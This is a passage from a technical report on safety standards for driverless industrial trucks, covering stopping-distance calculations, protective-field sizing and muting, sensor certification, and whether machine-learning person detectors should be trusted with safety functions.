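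Pilz illustrates the zones with an AGV in a production aisle. With at least 500 mm of clearance on each side, the AGV may travel at full speed. If someone is standing in the middle and the AGV can't pass with that clearance, it has to stop. If it could pass only by driving between 100 and 500 mm from the wall, that strip becomes an operating hazard zone, with a limit of 1.2 metres per second and extra warning signs. The software that steers around the person has no safety rating, so the site has to verify that the protective fields and the speed change correctly during the manoeuvre. When a truck's personnel detection is muted, the extract that TÜV Rheinland reproduces limits the truck's speed to 0.3 metres per second, which is also the limit for MiR's trucks when docking. Both accounts describe the 2020 edition. ISO updated the annex on zones in 2023, so site planners should take the clearances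 from the current text.

ISO put a draft of the standard's next edition to a ballot in June 2026, and the 2023 edition applies until it publishes the replacement. The German contents list in DIN's *Flurförderzeuge* (2026) shows separate test arrangements for trucks driving straight, turning and pivoting, and new tests for detecting people at the side. It also lists diagrams of the blind spots caused by forks and scissor lifts. The Washington worker was in a blind spot of this kind when the forks came down.

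One annex of the draft sets out alternative performance levels for functions that prevent collisions, which could let some makers meet a level other than the usual minimum. Another describes how to demonstrate level b for managing clearances with a localisation system. This could give a truck's estimate of its own position a modest safety role, whereas MiR currently tells customers not to rely on zones in the navigation map for safety.

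### American standards and trucks with robot arms

In the United States, ANSI/ITSDF B56.5 covers unmanned guided vehicles (AGVs) and the automated functions of manned ones, while ANSI/A3 R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots. According to *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025), R15.08 draws on both B56.5 and R15.06, the American standard for industrial robots. R15.08 has separate parts for the duties of the manufacturer, the integrator and the user. ISO 3691-4 covers all these vehicles in one document, whatever their makers call them. In the United States, a maker must first decide whether a vehicle such as Volvo's, which can detect obstacles but never leaves its route, is a guided vehicle or a mobile robot.

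B56.5 has a similar gap for people who appear suddenly. *Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods* (Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) quotes an exception for objects that enter the path inside the stopping distance, including a pedestrian who steps out "at the last instant". To find out what a vehicle does in that situation, the researchers, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used a winch to pull test pieces on a sled across an AGV's path, inside the 2-metre zone in which its scanner triggers a stop.

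With emergency stopping, the AGV slowed down but always came to rest beyond the test piece's path, so it would have hit a person there. It had no mechanical brake and coasted to a halt, which makes the result worse than it would be for most industrial trucks. Controlled braking stopped it faster. The positions recorded on board were off by half a metre on average, so the researchers couldn't always tell whether the test piece had been inside the stopping distance. The experiment does show that a late stop can still reduce the force of a collision, a benefit that a pass-or-fail test with a stationary cylinder doesn't measure. Pilz reports a 2019 edition of B56.5, so the 2012 wording may be out of date.

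If a truck carries a robot arm, the truck still falls under ISO 3691-4 and the arm falls under ISO 10218:2025. Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and part 2 covers their integration into a working application. An arm counts as an industrial robot whether it is bolted to the floor or to a mobile platform. In the United States, R15.08 covers the combination of vehicle and arm.

The integrator has to check for hazards that appear only when the truck and the arm work together. An arm that reaches out while the truck is moving could hit someone standing outside the truck's protective field. A maker could prevent this by locking the arm folded during travel. Otherwise the protective field has to cover the arm's full reach, and the stopping calculation has to include the movement of both machines.

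### Which sensors qualify

A sensor needs both a low rate of hardware failures and evidence that it can detect people reliably. The usual way to provide that evidence is through IEC 61496. Part 1 contains general requirements, part 2 covers light curtains, and part 3 covers safety laser scanners and other devices that detect light reflected from an object. ISO's truck standard cites parts 2 and 3, but IEC has since replaced the 2018 edition of part 3 that it cites.

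IEC 61496 also assigns each device a type, which limits the functions it can be used for. A safety laser scanner is normally type 3, suitable up to PL d, while many light curtains are type 4, suitable up to PL e. The SICK 3D camera with a PL c certificate could add protection above the scanner's plane, but by itself it does not meet the minimum for detecting people.

IEC 61496 can cover devices that use cameras. IEC has published technical specifications for cameras that watch for changes in a known background pattern and for pairs of cameras that measure depth. Both methods can detect an object without recognising it as a person. A detector that stops a vehicle only for people depends on classification, which part 3 of the standard does not cover.

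IEC TS 62998 is intended for sensors that the product standards don't adequately cover, and for combinations of sensors. The developer has to specify what the sensor must detect, at what distance and accuracy, and in what conditions, then show through tests and analysis that detection remains dependable when, for example, dust, rain or bright sunlight interferes. The sensor may also report a confidence level for a measurement, so that the truck can slow down when conditions deteriorate. These requirements suit a camera system much better than a test with two cylinders does. However, a technical specification has less standing than a full international standard, and ISO 3691-4:2023 does not include this one among the documents it relies on. A maker who uses it still has to persuade an assessor that the result is as good as a certified scanner.

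### Dangerous with nothing broken

Standards committees devised the failure rates for hardware that wears out or breaks. Engineers can estimate how often a relay sticks or a circuit fails, and add up the results. ISO 13849-1 gives no failure rate for software. It requires developers to write a specification of what the software must do, then build, review and test the software against it. This works well for software that selects a protective field according to speed, because someone can list every speed range and check that each one selects the right field.

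No such list exists for what people look like, so a learned detector may miss a crouching mechanic even when it runs on two computers that together meet level d. The calculated failure rate excludes these misses because no component has failed.

Adding a second computer does not help if it runs the same network as the first, since both will make the same mistake. The common-cause checklist gives points for separate cables and heat protection, but has no entry for two networks trained on the same images.

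Laser scanners can also be dangerous when nothing is broken, for instance if someone leans into the truck's path above the scan plane. But a scanner's blind spots follow from its height and how light behaves, so its maker can list them. Some problems also make the truck stop. When Bostelman and colleagues drove their AGV towards a shiny plate, it repeatedly stopped and started again. The sensor industry told them that strong reflections blind the scanner and that the standards require it to shut down when this happens. But a neural network that doesn't recognise a person may produce the same output as for an empty aisle, so nothing would trigger a stop.

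The test cylinders are also a poor check on a learned detector. A good detector might ignore a cylinder because it doesn't look like a person. A maker could add pictures of cylinders to the training images, but passing the test would then show very little about how well the truck detects people.

The draft revision of ISO 3691-4 does not resolve this. According to *ISO/DIS 3691-4* (2026), from the Finnish standards association SFS, the draft does not cover significant hazards related to "self-evolving behaviour or logic (e.g, artificial intelligence)". This exclusion might not apply to a detector that its maker trains once and then freezes, because the detector does not evolve on the truck, but the example in brackets could include any AI. Even if the draft covers a frozen detector, its contents list has no clause or annex on learned detection. A maker can show that the computer meets level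 d, but will need separate evidence of how often the detector misses people.

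## Calculating the distance a vehicle needs to stop

Even a detector that never misses anyone must detect people early enough for the truck to stop. The stopping distance depends on the truck's speed, how quickly its sensor, controls and brakes respond, and how hard it can brake. Engineers use this distance to set the length of the protective field and to identify collisions that faster detection could not prevent.

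### Reaction and braking

When a person enters the protective field, the truck at first keeps going at its original speed, v, because the brakes have not yet taken effect. If this reaction time is t, the truck travels v × t. The brakes then slow it at a steady rate, a. It takes v ÷ a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v ÷ 2, so it travels a further v² ÷ 2a. In total:

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a).

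The table shows illustrative calculations with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

| Speed (m/s) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Travel while reacting (m) | Travel while braking (m) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 1.13 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 1.61 | 2.1 |

Increasing a vehicle's speed by a third, from 1.5 to 2.0 metres per second, lengthens its stopping distance by about two thirds, because the braking part of that distance grows with the square of the speed.

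The reaction time is the sum of the sensing, processing and brake delays. The scanner in SICK's *S3000 Safety laser scanners* (2025) has a basic response time of 60 or 120 milliseconds. It takes longer if the engineer sets it to respond only after several consecutive sweeps detect an object, which avoids stops for a speck of dust. The safety controls then take time to process the signal, and the brakes to build up force. For example, 0.12 seconds for sensing, 0.08 for processing and 0.10 for the brakes make up the 0.3 seconds in the table. At 1.5 metres per second, every extra tenth of a second adds 15 cm to the stopping distance, whether the delay comes from a slow relay or from a learned detector that combines several camera frames.

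Deceleration depends on the load and the floor as well as the brakes. The braking force that slows a fully loaded MiR1200 at 1.0 m/s² would slow an empty one at 2.6 m/s². On a 3% downward slope, gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.3 m/s², which is the difference between the second and last rows of the table and adds half a metre to the stopping distance.

According to ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary of the driverless truck standard, the brakes must be able to stop the truck within the range of its personnel detection. They must do so at the speed, load, gradient and floor friction the manufacturer specifies. The load must also stay in place during the stop, so the manufacturer can't always shorten the distance by making the truck brake harder.

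### From stopping distance to protective field

The protective field has to be longer than the stopping distance. SICK adds these allowances:

- 100 mm for general measurement error.
- 200 mm if there is a retroreflector, a surface that sends light straight back to its source, less than a metre beyond the field's edge.
- Up to 150 mm for feet if the truck has little ground clearance, because the scanner detects a leg above the foot.
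- An amount for brake wear, which the engineer takes from the vehicle's documentation.

For the truck that stops in 1.6 metres, the first three allowances bring the illustrative field length to about 2.0 metres, before adding the allowance for brake wear. Load, slope and floor have no separate allowances, so the engineer has to measure or calculate the braking distance for the worst combination of them that the site permits.

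The allowances vary between scanners. SICK's *outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022), the manual for an outdoor model, calls for an allowance of 350 mm if there is a retroreflector within 6 metres. If the calculated distance is longer than the scanner's range, the engineer has to reduce the truck's speed and calculate again.

Since its 2024 edition, ISO 13855, the general standard on where to position safeguards, has also included allowances for scanner error and brake wear, according to Markus Erdorf, a consultant at the sensor maker Leuze, in Controls, Drives & Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025).

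### A person steps out from a blind corner

As an illustrative calculation, suppose a person steps out from behind a rack 1.0 metre ahead of a truck travelling at 1.5 metres per second. The scanner detects them at once. The truck covers 0.45 metres during its reaction time, which leaves 0.55 metres for braking at 1.0 m/s². Its speed when it reaches the person is

√(1.5² − 2 × 1.0 × 0.55) ≈ 1.1 metres per second.

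The truck hits the person about 0.7 seconds after they appear, even though every component has worked. Braking has removed about half of the truck's kinetic energy by then, but a fully loaded MiR1200 would still have about 1,100 joules.

A faster sensor would not have prevented this collision, because even with no reaction time the truck would need 1.13 metres to stop and would hit the person at 0.5 metres per second. If it had approached the corner at 1.1 metres per second, it would have stopped just in time. It could also have stopped from 1.5 metres per second if the site had opened up the corner so that the person came into view 2 metres away. The site has to provide sight lines and speed limits because detection can't replace them.

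Bostelman and colleagues created almost the same situation by pushing a leg-sized cylinder into an AGV's path 1 metre ahead of it. They chose that distance so that the AGV would hit the cylinder at 1 metre per second. At that speed, controlled braking cut the average deceleration distance from 0.72 metres, when the AGV coasted to a halt, to 0.23 metres. In faster runs, controlled braking made less difference, and the AGV kept its speed for a while before slowing down. The researchers could not tell whether the brakes had responded late or the software had calculated that there was still time to stop. A delay like this might not appear in any component's data sheet, so the maker needs to measure the reaction time on the complete vehicle.

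### When the person keeps walking

The calculation for a protective field includes the truck's speed but not the pedestrian's. SICK's manuals assume that the person "recognizes the danger and stands still". That is reasonable for someone watching the truck, but less so for an order picker reading a list. ISO 3691-4 likewise requires only that the truck stop before reaching a stationary person.

Engineers already allow for a person walking towards a fixed machine, and the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 sets the approach speed at 1.6 metres per second. As an illustration, suppose a person walks towards the truck at that speed. The truck takes 1.8 seconds to stop from 1.5 metres per second, and the person walks 2.9 metres in that time. The truck would have to detect the person about 4.5 metres away to stop before they met. With a 2.0-metre detection field, it would still be moving at about 1.1 metres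 per second when they met.

A 4.5-metre field would be impractical in many aisles, but a slower truck can use a shorter field. If the truck travels at 0.5 metres per second, it and the pedestrian together cover about 1.6 metres before it stops. With the same allowances as before, the 2.0-metre field is just long enough. Someone running could still reach the truck before it stopped. Austrian Standards notes that ISO 13855 does not consider people who approach by running, jumping or falling.

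The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 added a "dynamic separation distance" for mobile machines when a person's direction of approach is unknown. Erdorf describes it as "intended for the future". The final draft of the 2023 truck standard does not list ISO 13855 among the documents that form part of its requirements, and the truck standard takes precedence where the two differ. A maker can therefore still size the field for a person standing still. At a busy crossing, the risk assessment should still include the calculation for a walking person.

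In the United States, experiments by Bostelman and colleagues led the committee behind ANSI/ITSDF B56.5 to agree on stricter wording about people who appear suddenly. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017) quotes a proposed amendment under which the vehicle must start braking but "may not be expected to stop in time". Makers should check the wording in the current edition of B56.5, ANSI/ITSDF's *Safety Standard for Driverless, Automatic Guided Industrial Vehicles* (2024). ASTM's optional test measures how much a late stop helps. A technician pushes a leg-sized cylinder into the path of a vehicle moving at half its rated speed, then repeats the test at full rated speed, while a camera films the cylinder and vehicle against a grid on the floor.

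### Switching fields with speed and steering

Trucks switch between stored fields because a truck that always used the field for its top speed would stop for objects it had plenty of room to avoid. Each field must be long enough for the highest speed in its range, so a field that covers 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second must be long enough for a truck moving at 1.5 metres per second.

A wrong choice can be as dangerous as a broken scanner. For illustration, if a truck needs 1.6 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second but is moving at 2.0 metres per second when it brakes for a person 1.6 metres away, it hits them at about 1.4 metres per second. SICK therefore calls for two independent signals for switching by speed, such as those from two encoders that measure wheel rotation.

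The longer field must be active before the truck speeds up and stay active until the truck has slowed down. A person may already be standing inside the new field when it switches on, so a late switch leaves less room to stop. SICK's manual lists delays that the engineer has to compensate for by switching earlier. For illustration, routing signals through a second scanner could add 80 milliseconds, during which a truck moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 12 cm.

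Steering changes the shape of the field as well as its length. In a turn, a straight field would cover floor the truck won't cross and miss people on the inside of the curve. SICK's outdoor manual tells engineers to consider turning separately when calculating the field length. They also have to include the path of the truck's rear corners and any trailer, which may swing wide or cut inside the turn.

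### What a flat scanning plane misses

The stopping calculation works only if the scanner detects whichever part of the person the truck would hit first, and if the engineer measures the distance from the foremost part of the truck or load. Suppose a pole sticks out 0.6 metres beyond the front of a truck with a 2.0-metre field. When a person's leg enters the field, the pole is 1.4 metres away. The truck needs 1.6 metres to stop, so the pole hits the person at about 0.6 metres per second.

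A worker bending over a low pallet may have their head half a metre closer to the truck than their shins, which is far more than the allowance for feet. The raised forks of a parked forklift can be entirely above the scan plane, so the truck may not stop for them.

Each additional flat scanner detects objects only in the plane it scans. Bostelman and colleagues showed that four scanners, two horizontal and two vertical, left large gaps in front of an AGV. In their 2012 tests, a vertical scanner detected an overhanging ladder, a metal plate and a mock fork, and the AGV stopped before touching them. If the plate had been further to one side, the scanner would have missed it. 3D sensors also detected the plate, but their field of view was too narrow to cover the full front of the vehicle. Certified 3D sensors are now available, but a buyer still has to check that they cover the truck's full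 width and height at the required stopping distance.

### Docking and the temptation to shrink fields

A truck can dock by switching to a small protective field that leaves out the station but still covers the gaps beside it, instead of muting its field. Where it fits, this docking field is safer than muting because it can still stop the truck for someone standing in one of those gaps. IEC 62046, the IEC's standard on applying protective sensors, covers muting and automatic field selection in separate clauses (IEC, 2026).

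With the scanner's field muted, the example truck is limited to 0.3 metres per second and would stop in about 14 cm, but the scanner no longer triggers the stop. Instead, the truck's contact bumper, if it has one, has to touch something, or someone has to press the emergency stop. A fully loaded MiR1200 has only about 90 joules of kinetic energy at this speed, but its motors can keep pushing and crush a person against the station. The table that TÜV Rheinland reproduces from the 2020 truck standard therefore classes such an area as an operating hazard zone and requires floor markings or extra warnings. Muting must also start and end in the right place. If it depended only on the truck's estimate of its own position, an error in that estimate could leave the truck without personnel detection in an open aisle.

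Needless stops create pressure to shrink the protective fields used for normal driving. The field has to be wider than the truck as well as longer than its stopping distance. In an illustrative calculation with SICK's three fixed allowances on each side, a truck 0.8 metres wide needs a field 1.7 metres wide, which would never be clear in a 1.6-metre aisle. DGUV also warns that a scanner may accidentally detect parts of its surroundings. MHL News' *New AGV Capabilities are Safety Driven* points out that one stopped AGV on a shared route holds up all those behind it. *How AGV protective fields influence productivity* lists fewer stoppages, higher speeds and closer working among the benefits of short fields.

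Shortening the protective field without slowing the truck can leave it too little distance to stop. In this illustrative case, if a site cut the field from 2.0 metres to 1.3 metres and kept the speed at 1.5 metres per second, the truck could hit a person, even one standing still, at about 0.7 metres per second. At 1.0 metre per second, the 1.3-metre field would be long enough before allowing for brake wear, and the truck would take about seven seconds longer to travel a 20-metre aisle.

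Sites can avoid many stops without reducing protection. SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* recommends using a warning field to slow the truck early, so that people and objects rarely enter the protective field. As the truck slows, it can safely switch to a shorter protective field. If the warning field misses someone, the truck approaches them faster than intended, but the protective field for its actual speed is still active.

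## Choosing what machine learning is allowed to decide

A maker can use a learned detector to plan routes, to slow the truck before anyone reaches the protective field, to shrink that field when nobody is in view, or to replace the scanner. Each successive use makes a person's safety depend more on the detector.

### Four designs

In the most cautious design, the detector only helps to plan the truck's path, and a certified scanner can stop the truck whatever the planner does. If the detector misses a worker, the planner may steer towards them, but the scanner stops the truck when the worker's legs enter the protective field. After a false alarm, the truck takes a detour or waits for a person who isn't there. Poor planning still makes the truck less safe, because a truck that often drives towards people relies more on its scanner, and a scanner fault is then more likely to happen when someone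 is in the way.

A maker can also let the detector add protection but never reduce it. The detector may slow the truck or trigger an extra stop, while the scanner still uses the full field for the truck's measured speed. A set of workshop slides, *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026), gives speed limits that would suit this design: 1.0 metre per second within 2 metres of a person, and 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre.

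Slowing a truck early can prevent collisions that its scanner alone can't. With a 2.0-metre scanner field, the example truck can stop in time for someone walking towards it if it is travelling at 0.5 metres per second, but not at 1.5. For the truck to slow from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second before the walker enters the field, the detector would have to recognise them from about 5.5 metres away, assuming the same reaction time and brakes.

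If the detector misses someone, the scanner still protects them as well as it would alone. A false alarm delays the vehicle. For example, if each false alarm made it drive 5 metres at 0.5 instead of 1.5 metres per second, it would lose about 7 seconds, and a hundred false alarms a day would add up to about 11 minutes.

This holds only while nobody relies on the detector. If a site raises its speed limit because the trucks now slow down for people, trucks will approach anyone the detector misses at a higher speed than before. The truck also has to keep selecting its field from its measured speed, because it takes time to slow down after the detector's command.

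A detector that can relax protection is more dangerous. A truck whose detector can only add caution stops when

scanner detects an object OR detector reports a person.

A truck whose detector can cancel the scanner's stop brakes only when

scanner detects an object AND detector reports a person.

If the truck stops when either the scanner or the machine-learning detector reports a person (OR), it still stops for everyone the scanner detects, but if both must report the person (AND), a single miss by the detector cancels a correct signal from the scanner. Shrinking the scanner's field when the detector reports no one creates the same risk in the strip of floor the field no longer covers. A false alarm from the detector does little harm in this case, because the field stays at full size and the truck is no slower than it would be without the detector. The engineer should therefore choose a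 threshold that reports too many people rather than too few, although every false alarm loses some of the time the detector was supposed to save.

The chip maker NVIDIA published a design of this kind in June 2026, for driverless forklifts that load trailers. Onboard sensors can mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, which slows the forklift to a crawl or stops it. In this design, learned software tracks people through cameras around the loading area. While the forklift is inside the trailer and the software finds no workers in the area, a separate controller mutes the forklift's onboard safety system. The controller reactivates the safety system when a worker enters the area, or when a monitor detects that the lights have dimmed or steam has covered a camera.

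If the software misses a worker in good light, the monitor may not detect a fault, and the forklift then keeps driving with its own protection muted. NVIDIA's software discards messages that arrive late, so an integrator has to make sure that the protection can't stay muted because a late "worker entered" message was discarded. One way is to mute it only while fresh all-clear messages keep arriving. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept, but a site would still need a certified system and evidence of how often its cameras miss people.

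When the detector is the stop function and there is no scanner as backup, a person it misses is protected only by the truck's bumper, if the truck has one, and only on contact. A false alarm brings the truck to a full stop. If the software keeps mistaking a coat on a hook for a person, the truck stays there until somebody walks over to deal with it. The Washington accident began with a worker doing that kind of task.

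The truck standard is also an obstacle. It requires personnel detection to comply with IEC 61496 (Texas Instruments, 2025), and the part of IEC 61496 on laser scanners excludes complex classification.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies these uses

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469, divides the subject into three:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a detector that triggers the stop or shrinks the field.
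- Conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, such as a scanner on a truck with a learned planner.
- AI that engineers use to design or develop safety functions.

The development category is easy to overlook because the finished truck may contain no AI. If an engineer uses an AI tool to write the code that selects protective fields, the tool's mistakes could still end up in every truck.

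The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the same text under the title *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The text's classification scheme gives each use of AI a usage level based on how directly the AI can affect safety. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on a driverless truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions | A detector that triggers the stop or mutes the scanner |
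| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | Software that reports a dirty lens to maintenance staff |
| B1 | Development only, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that writes the code for selecting fields |
| B2 | Development only, for a function that makes no automated decisions | A tool that writes the code for a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A detector that slows the truck early |
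| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect | Software that counts pallets on its own computer |

A learned planner that drives towards people fits the report's example of level C, rather than level D, because it changes how often a safety system has to act. Level C also includes AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. A detector that slows the truck early would therefore no longer be in level C if the site's risk assessment came to depend on it.

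NVIDIA's design is better classified as level A1, because the decision to mute depends on what the learned software reports. A maker might argue that the design avoids A1 because a conventional controller, isolated from the AI computer, makes the final decision. But that controller has no other way to detect whether a worker is there.

The scheme also has three technology classes. In class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards alone are not enough, but developers can identify extra methods that reduce the risk enough. In class III, no known methods do so. Components of one product can fall into different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

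For class II, the developer must work out suitable requirements for the usage level. For class III, the scheme offers no acceptable route at any level from A1 to C. Read strictly, this rules out even a detector that can only add caution. The maker would have to show that the detector is really class II, or separate it from the safety function thoroughly enough for it to count as level D. Levels A1 to C also allow learning only during development, so a detector that kept learning from each shift would not qualify.

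ISO and IEC do not specify how many missed people separate class II from class III, which leaves the hardest judgement open. They present the scheme as an example in a technical report, which sets no requirements that a maker could certify against. They give the same three-way division for the report's planned successor, the TS 22440 series of technical specifications. Voting on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026.

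### Treating every large object as a person

Vu (2020), in *Advanced vision and the future of robot safety in manufacturing*, describes a rule that does not require recognising people. Vu was chief technology officer of Veo Robotics, whose FreeMove system uses 3D sensors around the edge of a fixed robot cell. FreeMove classifies the space as empty, occupied or unknown. It treats unknown space as occupied, partly because dark jeans may reflect too little infrared light for a sensor to detect the wearer's legs. It then treats any object large enough to contain a person as a person, unless someone labelled it as a workpiece during setup.

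A truck with a safety laser scanner already follows a cruder version of this rule, since it stops for almost anything wider than 70 mm. Veo adds a list of exceptions, which are much harder to manage on a moving vehicle than in a robot cell. In a cell, the sensors stay still and the staff know what should be there, while a truck passes hundreds of objects that other people moved that morning.

If a site labels a fixed rack on the truck's map so that the truck needn't stop for it, the truck must know its position accurately enough to apply the label only to the rack. If its estimate is off by half a metre, as the onboard positions were in tests by Bostelman and colleagues, the label could cover a person standing beside the rack.

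Alternatively, the truck could stop for every object except those that a learned detector positively identified as harmless, such as pallets. This is safer than stopping only for recognised people, because a mechanic in a posture missing from the training data might fit no category, and the truck would then stop. But the software could still label a worker crouching against a stack of pallets as part of the stack. The size test would also miss a hand reaching out from behind a crate, because the hand is not large enough to contain a person, so the truck would have to treat the hidden space behind the crate as occupied too.

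Hidden space is where the rule breaks down on a truck. There is some behind every rack end and parked forklift, and a truck that treated all of it as occupied would have to be ready to stop at each one. In the illustrative calculation for a blind corner, the truck could approach at up to 1.1 metres per second if a person stepped out 1 metre ahead and stood still. If they walk towards it at 1.6 metres per second, its speed v has to satisfy

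0.3v + v²/2 + 1.6 × (0.3 + v) ≤ 1,

which limits it to about 0.26 metres per second. Few sites would accept trucks that crept past every rack at that speed. They could open up the corners, keep people out of the aisle, or get a view of the hidden space from somewhere else.

### Cameras mounted in the building

A ceiling camera can cover the far side of a rack. NVIDIA lists walls, loads, workers and other vehicles among the things that block a truck's onboard sensors. Quartz (2026) gives the example of a driverless forklift that adjusts its speed to conditions around a blind corner.

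The integrator has to decide how fast the truck approaches the corner when it receives no message from the cameras. It could approach at 1.5 metres per second and slow down if the cameras report a person, or approach at 1.1 and speed up if they report that the area is clear. If the network drops a message, the first design leaves the truck going too fast, while the second keeps it slow. If the software misses a person, the truck goes too fast under either design. Speeding up when the area is reported clear would save about 1.2 seconds over the last 5 metres, which is a small benefit for making a safety function depend on a learned detector and a wireless network.

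The cameras' information is also slightly out of date. At Volvo, each camera sends pictures for obstacle detection ten times a second, as Brorsson and colleagues describe, so a picture can be a tenth of a second old before the next one arrives. If processing and the network bring the total delay to 0.3 seconds, for example, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a truck driving towards them at 1.5 come 0.9 metres closer in that time. If the truck then loses its connection for half a second while switching between Wi-Fi access points, they come about another 1.6 metres closer. To calculate stopping distance, the engineer therefore needs the longest delay that the system allows before the truck slows down by itself, rather than the average delay.

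Volvo's fifteen cameras cover the robots' whole operating area, mostly from about 8 metres up. But a ceiling camera has no view beneath a raised load, where the worker in Washington was, and moving a machine or storage rack can create a new blind spot.

Extra cameras do not necessarily provide a backup. Where two of Volvo's cameras cover the same patch of floor, the shared map uses only one of them, usually the closer one. If a site runs the same learned model on every camera, a posture that the model misses on one camera may well be missed on the next. Cameras also share processors. One graphics processor at Volvo can handle up to 25 cameras, so a site that connected that many to one processor, with no spare, could lose its view of a whole hall if the processor failed. The radar and bumper on Volvo's robots would still work, because neither needs the network.

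### What makers had certified by late 2026

Certified 3D sensors for mobile vehicles were on sale by late 2026, but the certified part measured distance and did not use machine learning to recognize people. The only certified product in the table that uses machine learning is for stationary machines.

| Product | How it detects people | Certified level | Main certified use | Learned recognition |
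|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK safeVisionary2 | Times reflected light in 3D | PL c | Mobile robots and other machines | No |
| Sonair ADAR One | Times ultrasonic echoes in 3D | SIL 2 and PL d | Mobile robots and other machines | No |
| Invanta NeuraSafe | AI camera sensor | SIL 1 | Stationary machinery | Yes |

SICK's safeVisionary2 camera, which covers space above a laser scanner's plane, has a safety range of 2 metres (Robotics & Automation News, 2023). The example truck needs 2.6 metres to stop from 2.0 metres per second, so the camera could not protect people at that speed. At 1.5 metres per second, the truck would stop in 1.6 metres, leaving only 0.4 metres for measurement error and brake wear.

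Sonair's sensor reaches the level that ISO 3691-4 requires for personnel detection. Wessling (2026), in *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified*, reports the company's 30 June announcement of the certification. New Equipment Digest says the assessment covered IEC 61496 and calls the device the first 3D sensor certified for human-robot safety. SICK's 3D camera already had its PL c certificate, so Sonair's device can only be the first in a narrower category, such as 3D sensors at PL d.

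Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced that its camera sensor had been certified to safety integrity level 1. That level covers the same failure rates as PL b and c, which are lower levels than a driverless truck needs. The company has used its sensors around presses, crushers and robotic lines. For AGV route control, it offers a different camera, NeuraSmart, as a complementary safety system. The certificate shows that an assessor can accept a learned detector as a safety function at a modest level, at least around machines that stay in one place.

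Other products are easy to mistake for certified personnel detection:

- Ouster describes its Rev8 3D lidars as "designed for" PL d certification, which is not the same as having it.
- Sensory Robotics (2026) has a UL-certified 3D system, but it protects people around an existing industrial robot rather than a truck.
- RealSense released person detection for its cameras as a beta version, according to *Automate 2026* (2026).
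- TÜV SÜD has a voluntary test mark for low-risk AI, including AI in transport vehicles inside warehouses. A buyer should not treat it as a performance level for stopping.

Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute developing machine-learning person detection for industry, says that technical and legislative challenges still keep AI out of safety-critical settings. Invanta's certificate is an exception. A buyer who needs PL d for a driverless truck should still ask which component is certified, because if the truck combines a certified scanner with an AI camera, the certificate may cover only the scanner.

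### Whether AI should ever be responsible for safety

In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (July 2026), Michael Bearman argued against relying on AI for safety because nobody can predict how an AI system will behave in every situation, or always explain its mistakes afterwards. Bearman wants the part that stops the robot to follow logic that engineers can verify, and to work even when the navigation software has misread the scene. Bearman is chief legal and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, which makes autonomous mobile robots (AMRs), according to the magazine's author page, *Michael Bearman*.

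Bearman compares such errors to a chatbot's invented facts, except that in a warehouse they affect how a 3,000-pound vehicle moves. The comparison is loose, since a detector identifies objects and doesn't compose answers. But both can be wrong without giving any sign of it, and a truck can switch to a safe state only after some sign of trouble.

In the only accident Bearman describes, a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018, and 24 workers went to hospital. The accident did not involve an AI error. According to Bearman, the safety system had never accounted for what the robot was carrying. Verifiable logic didn't help because nobody had listed the hazard, and a flat scanner can be certified and still miss a person's head for the same reason.

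Sensor makers such as SICK and Sonair point to gaps in what flat scanners cover. Pepperl+Fuchs says the usual certified systems could not monitor the space just ahead of a forklift's fork tips. The gaps are real, but all three companies sell distance-measuring sensors to fill them. Their argument supports better coverage but does little to support learned recognition.

NVIDIA argues more directly for AI. It says conventional sensors can't tell a trailer wall from a hazard, so they stop the forklift unnecessarily, and that its building-mounted cameras reduce both safety incidents and false stops. Fewer stops could result from better detection or from less protection, so to support the safety claim, NVIDIA would need to show how often the cameras miss a worker while the forklift's own protection is muted.

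Bearman's article concludes that the systems that make robots autonomous should not be the ones that keep workers safe, which is a narrower claim than its title. A learned detector with its own camera and computer could meet that condition, but it would still not meet the demand for verifiable logic. Letting a detector slow the truck early, while a certified system remains responsible for stopping it, meets both requirements. This would not help the forklift stuck outside the trailer, because the scanner would still detect the walls and stop it.

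Whether cameras would make that forklift safer depends on what the site does now. If it already mutes the scanners for every trailer, cameras that turn them back on when they detect a worker would make people safer, even if the cameras missed some. If its forklifts now crawl into trailers with their scanners active, muting the scanners and relying on the same cameras would speed up loading but expose workers to a new danger.

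## Finding the conditions in which a learned detector misses people

Whatever decisions the maker leaves to a learned detector, someone has to find out which people it misses before trucks encounter them at work. The search starts with the operating conditions, the stated limits of lighting, layout, people, loads and speeds within which the system is meant to be safe.

### Stating the operating conditions

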